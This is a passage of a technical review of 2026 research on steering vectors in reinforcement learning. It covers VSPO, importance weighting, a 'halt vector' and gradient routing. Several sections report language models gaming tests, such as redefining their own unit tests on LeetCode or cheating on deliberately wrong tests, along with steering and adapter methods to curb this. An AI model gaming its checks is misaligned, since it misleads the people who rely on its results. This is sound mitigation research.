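VSPO (Vector-Steered Policy Optimization), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, begins by building a vector for the target behavior, such as an expert style of explanation. In that example, the policy, Qwen3-4B, gets up to five attempts to answer a question correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrites the correct answer once for experts and once for beginners. The researchers keep a pair only if both rewrites are still correct and a judge gives one an expertise score of at least 70 out of 100 and the other at most 30. They average the difference in the policy's activations between the two rewrites over 200 pairs and pick the layer where steering works best. They then scale the vector so that a strength of 1 moves a response to roughly the end of the observed range of scores. Training uses smaller strengths, from −0.3 to 0.3.

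Each of the five replies to a prompt receives the correctness reward plus λα, where α is its steering strength, so the bonus varies by only 0.6λ within a group. If a correct answer receives 1, a wrong reply can outscore a correct one only when λ exceeds 1.67. The projection in the persona-vector run had no such limit.

When all five replies are wrong, the policy learns nothing from them under ordinary GRPO. In VSPO, the bonus still differs between replies, and dividing by the standard deviation turns it into advantages of −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41, however small λ is. The policy then learns to write more like its most strongly steered wrong answer.

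The table gives results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Each reinforcement learning run lasted 100 steps.

| Training | Expert target: expertise score | Expert target: accuracy (%) | Beginner target: expertise score | Beginner target: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 44.0 | 26.3 | 44.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 200 teacher-written answers | 45.0 | 66.3 | 21.4 | 64.9 |
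| GRPO with a judge's style score in the reward | 30.6 | 63.5 | 25.8 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with style instructions during sampling | 30.5 | 59.2 | 26.1 | 52.9 |
| VSPO | 64.3 | 75.4 | 12.4 | 73.7 |

VSPO moved the style furthest in both directions and had the highest accuracy. The accuracy gain is hard to interpret because fine-tuning on only 200 answers had already raised accuracy by 22 points. The original model probably lost marks for something simple, such as answer formatting.

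Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the contrasting rewrites and graded the final style, so its grades may be biased toward the kind of expert style it writes. Qwen3-4B, used as a second judge, also scored VSPO well above fine-tuning (73.6 versus 52.9). Yet the only expert-style answer Zhang and colleagues print still defines the basic terms and works through all ten options, which the instructions for expert answers discourage.

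The test of resistance to misleading context shows most clearly why steering helps. When the user suggests a wrong answer, the original model gets only 23.6 percent of questions right. Correctness is the only goal here, but many groups in plain GRPO contain no correct reply to learn from. Steering toward independent reasoning makes a correct reply more likely, and VSPO reached 64.2 percent. However, the vector may represent more than independence. The researchers kept only correct answers on the independent side and only incorrect ones on the sycophantic side, so the difference between them also includes whatever separates right answers from wrong ones.

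### Learning from text that the unsteered policy didn't write

GRPO's update assumes that the policy being trained wrote the replies. In VSPO, a steered version of that policy wrote four out of five. Zhang and colleagues compute every token's probability with the steering vector switched off and don't correct for the difference. GRPO's clip doesn't correct for it either, because it compares the current policy with the one from before the update, both unsteered.

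Ignoring this kind of mismatch can ruin a training run. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) describes a related method that uses hints in the prompt, instead of a vector, to help the policy solve hard problems during training. Updating the policy as if it had written the replies without the hints reinforced too strongly the text that was likely only with the hints. The gradients grew early in training, and the reward eventually collapsed. The collapse was prevented by multiplying each reply's contribution to the update by an importance weight, which is the reply's probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint.

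Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, apply a similar weight to steered rollouts, token by token:

w = min(c, probability without steering / probability with steering)

If steering raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the token counts for a quarter as much. The cap c stops a few tokens from dominating the update. The correction is partial because it treats each token separately and ignores that the preceding text also came from the steered policy.

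Their method uses the verifier's score as the whole reward, with no steering bonus. It pairs correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, sorts the differences in activation into three clusters, and averages each cluster to get a direction. The policy generates eight replies to each problem, two without steering and two steered along each direction. The method recalculates the directions from new solutions during training. On six tests of visual mathematics, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct averaged 55.7 percent after this training, compared with 50.3 for GRPO and 53.0 for the best alternative. On text-only mathematics, the gain over GRPO was 4.9 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 1.9 points for one with 8 billion.

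VSPO couldn't adopt a full correction without losing its bonus. Weighting steered replies by their unsteered probability turns an average over steered text into an average over unsteered text, and for any fixed steering strength α,

average over the unsteered policy of α ∇ log π(y | x) = 0

because the probabilities of all replies must still add up to 1 after the update. Apart from the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, the corrected bonus therefore teaches the policy nothing. The uncorrected bonus works as a form of imitation, in which the policy copies what it wrote at positive strengths and avoids what it wrote at negative ones. If steering leaves the text unchanged, the two effects largely cancel over many groups.

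VSPO's runs didn't collapse, possibly because the steered text stayed close to what the policy would have written without steering. Even at the largest steering strength, the original model assigned much higher probability to steered text than to text produced by prompting or rewriting. The runs were also short and had a KL penalty.

We can learn little about the mismatch from the theory behind VSPO. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, VSPO needs fewer steps than GRPO with a style reward. But the proof assumes that the unsteered policy is exactly the average of a positively steered and a negatively steered one. Steering could then at most double the probability of any reply, so behavior that the policy rarely shows would stay rare, even though VSPO's main purpose is to bring it out.

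### Building a steering effect into the weights

In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) trained a model to reproduce a steering effect by matching steered activations, without reinforcement learning. They wanted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open-weight reasoning model, to stop thinking once it knows the answer. Its estimated confidence levels off after a median of about 1,650 tokens, but in the same responses it goes on thinking for a median of about 3,700.

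They first tried rewards and examples that act on the text alone.

| Objective | Result | Jayabahu and Adeleke's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a length penalty | 5.9% less thinking | One score for about 5,000 tokens can't show where to stop |
| GRPO with a length budget for each problem | At most 4.5% less | The same |
| Fine-tuning on shortened solutions | No shorter | The tokens that end the reasoning make up 0.34% of the loss |
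| SimPO, a preference method that averages over tokens | No effect | Averaging cancels the difference in length |
| DPO, preferring the shorter solution | No shorter | The short solution is the start of the long one, so discouraging one discourages both |
| Fine-tuning with extra weight on the stopping tokens | 13% shorter at a cost of 4 points of accuracy, or 49% at a cost of 24 | The model learns a general rule to stop early |

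The first two rows are weak evidence against length penalties in general. Jayabahu and Adeleke cite another group's reinforcement learning run, which shortened answers to MATH problems by 36 percent and lost 2.2 points of accuracy. They don't claim to beat a well-tuned penalty.

Their halt vector is the difference between activations after and before the point where the model settles on the right answer, averaged over 457 solutions. Adding it at layer 18, scaled to a tenth of the usual activation norm, shortened responses by 31 percent, but accuracy fell from 72 to about 56 percent because the vector also stopped the model before it had an answer. The researchers therefore wanted the effect to begin only once the model could answer correctly. To find that point in each training problem, they cut the reasoning off at various places, made the model answer, and noted the earliest place where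 the answer was correct.

The obvious training target was a high projection onto the halt vector after that point. It backfired. In the run that raised the projection most, the model thought for 43 percent longer and its accuracy fell from 81 to 57 percent. What worked was to specify the entire activation at each token t:

h*(t) = h_base(t) + s(t) × c × v

where h_base is the original model's activation, v is the halt vector with length one, c is the steering strength, and s(t) reaches its maximum at the point where the model is ready to answer. The researchers trained small added weights in the layers up to 18 and left the later layers unchanged. After training on 24 problems, the model thought 20 to 24 percent less on five held-out sets of problems with no vector applied, and accuracy changed by between −2.0 and +2.7 points. The same recipe with a random vector made thinking slightly longer.

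Jayabahu and Adeleke think the projection target failed because it left the rest of the activation free to change. For each unit of movement along the vector, models trained on the projection moved at least 5.2 units in other directions, compared with at most 3.7 for models trained on the full activation. But when the researchers penalized movement in other directions, movement along the vector nearly vanished too, so they couldn't test the explanation. With the sycophancy persona vector, too, the projection moved as intended but the behavior didn't follow. In Jayabahu and Adeleke's experiment, however, gradients passed through the activations, so the result is weak evidence about a reward that the policy can affect only through its text.

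The effect was also easy to lose. When a single run used 150 problems instead of 24, thinking length fell by only 0.2 percent. The loss also trains the model to reproduce its full-length solutions, and with more training that part of the loss dominated. Averaging the weights from several separate 24-problem runs preserved the effect.

### Separating hacking from honest updates

A vector might instead determine which weights learn from a response. In *gradient routing*, developers direct updates from unwanted behavior into a part of the model that they later delete. Once that part starts to learn the behavior, it tends to absorb related updates too, so the method still works when 40 to 50 percent of the bad examples have no label. It still needs some labels, and in a forum post, an experimenter described trying to replace them with a steering vector for hacking.

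The test used Qwen3-4B and the LeetCode loophole that lets a solution redefine its own tests. At first the vector seemed to work perfectly, cutting hacking in the deployed model from 32 percent to zero, but so did a vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves. To save time, the experimenter had added ready-made hacks from another model to the training batches, but no ready-made honest solutions, so almost any meaningful direction could separate the inserted text from the policy's own.

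With this flaw removed, the vectors classified solutions too imprecisely to route updates. The experimenter measured this with an F-score from 0 to 1, weighted more toward avoiding false alarms than catching every hack. No vector built without labels reached 0.5, while a direction fitted to the true labels reached 0.69. Wu and Tang's shortcut direction had separated cheating from other responses with an AUROC of 0.97 on a similar loophole, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because even a classifier that separates the two well can raise mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. If 2 percent of responses are hacks, a classifier that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest is wrong about nearly three quarters of the responses it flags.

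The experimenter then used the vector only to initialize two adapters, which are small sets of added weights. One initially pointed toward hacking and the other away from it, and the experimenter hoped each would attract the training updates that matched its direction. After training, the model hacked 52.9 percent of the time with both adapters active. Resetting the hacking adapter to its initial state lowered the rate to 19.5 percent.

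The vector may not have caused much of that reduction. When the experimenter swapped the signs, so that the adapter kept for deployment was the one pointing toward hacking, the deployed model hacked 22 percent of the time, almost the same rate as with the original signs. With the original signs, the deployed model also solved only about 17 percent of problems. Removing half of what the model had learned may account for much of the drop in hacking.

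### Leaving the vector on

No training is necessary if the vector can stay on during use. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on Qwen3.5-27B, using programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests that the model could pass only by cheating. Without steering, the model cheated on 27 percent of these tasks and solved 75 percent of the original, uncorrupted ones.

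One of their methods is *activation capping*, which changes an activation only when its projection onto the hacking direction v exceeds a threshold τ:

h ← h − max(0, v·h − τ) v

With v = (1, 0) and τ = 2, capping changes the activation (3, 4) to (2, 4) and leaves (1, 4) unchanged. Capping reduced cheating to 3 percent or less without a significant loss of ability. The researchers also optimized a vector directly to make honest continuations more likely and cheating ones less likely. Adding this vector reduced cheating to zero, and the model solved 82 percent of the original tasks. But simply prompting the model with a list of principles against cheating reduced the rate to 2 percent. Meek and colleagues expect the prompt to be less reliable in very long sessions.

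Vectors found in programming tasks also reduced cheating on questions in ordinary language, after the researchers used 91 examples to choose new thresholds. The policy never trained under these interventions, so it had no chance to adapt to them. The low cheating rates don't show that capping would still work if developers left it on during reinforcement learning, when cheating that stayed below the threshold would earn reward.

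### How much of reinforcement learning is a fixed shift?

Moving a steering effect into the weights would be easier if ordinary reinforcement learning already did something similar. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied image and video generators that others had improved with reinforcement learning. They tried to reproduce the improvement by adding fixed vectors, the same for every prompt, to the original models. The vectors recovered 90.0 to 96.3 percent of the reward gain in six image models, and 89.8 and 111.9 percent in two video models.

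The researchers fitted the vectors so that the steered model's output matched the trained model's. The usual method, averaging the difference in activations, did much worse, recovering as little as 12 percent of the gain in one image model. The researchers also ran reinforcement learning that changed only the vectors, and it slightly exceeded the gains from ordinary training on both rewards they tried.

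As in a steered judge, the later layers can turn one fixed vector into different effects on different prompts. When Meral and colleagues blocked image tokens from reading the altered text tokens, most of the gain disappeared in both the steered and the trained models. Steering and training therefore seem to work through the same part of the network, though the shifts produced by the trained weights vary between prompts.

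The vectors also reproduced the side effects of training. Reinforcement learning on a human preference score reduced one image model's color variation to 55 percent of its original level and the variety among images for the same prompt to 52 percent. The fitted vectors reduced them to 54 and 52 percent. Limiting training to a few vectors may therefore not prevent a policy from overfitting its reward, because a fixed shift is enough to produce some of the unwanted changes.

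Language models show a similar pattern in mathematics. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that vectors trained by reinforcement learning can match full training on standard tests, though it tried only a narrow range of training settings. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) adds that matching full training requires a vector at every layer. For a robot-control model, *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recovers 50 to 90 percent of the gain from training by adding the shift that training had caused. On one set of tasks, doubling that shift lowered the robot's success rate to 73.2 percent, below the 82.8 percent it reached without training.

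### Is exploitation different here?

VSPO's bonus doesn't depend on wording, so it rules out the kind of exploit found on Countdown. But the correctness reward can still be exploited, and steering could make its flaws easier to find. Suppose a loophole appears in one of every thousand unsteered replies, but in one of fifty at a certain steering strength. A group of five with one reply at that strength would then contain the loophole about 2.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent without steering. The experiments with steered rollouts don't test this risk, because they mostly used questions with definite answers that a program can check.

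VSPO can also push a behavior too far without exploitation. The bonus always favors the more strongly steered reply, however expert or brief the policy's normal style has become. Zhang and colleagues found that the same vector kept raising expertise scores throughout training. Only the correctness reward and the KL penalty limit the behavior, so developers need to decide when to stop. The bonus also rewards anything else the vector changes. If the expert vector makes answers sound more certain, the policy learns false certainty along with expertise.

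Whether the behavior lasts without the vector depends on whether the vector is on during the update. VSPO computes the update with the vector off, so training has to build the behavior into the weights. If the vector stays on during the update, it can supply the behavior, which leaves little pressure on the weights to change. Researchers have used this to keep a model from picking up an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues tried that group's method for teaching expertise, the score was 30.7 and accuracy was 44.8 percent, close to the original model's 26.3 and 44.0 percent.

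| Work | Role of the vector | Tested without the vector after training? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Steers rollouts and sets a bonus | Yes, the behavior remained |
| Zeng and colleagues | Steers rollouts | Yes, the gain remained |
| Jayabahu and Adeleke | Defines target activations | Yes, thinking remained shorter |
| Adapter initialization | Sets the adapters' starting weights | Yes, with the hacking adapter reset |
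| Meek and colleagues | Steers the finished model | No training, and the unsteered model cheats at its original rate |
| Meral and colleagues | Replaces the weight changes | No, removing the vectors restores the original model |

The tests without the steering vector mostly used the same kinds of tasks as training. They show that the behavior carries over to the unsteered model on those tasks, but a policy that learned under steering to resist one style of misleading prompt could still fail on another.
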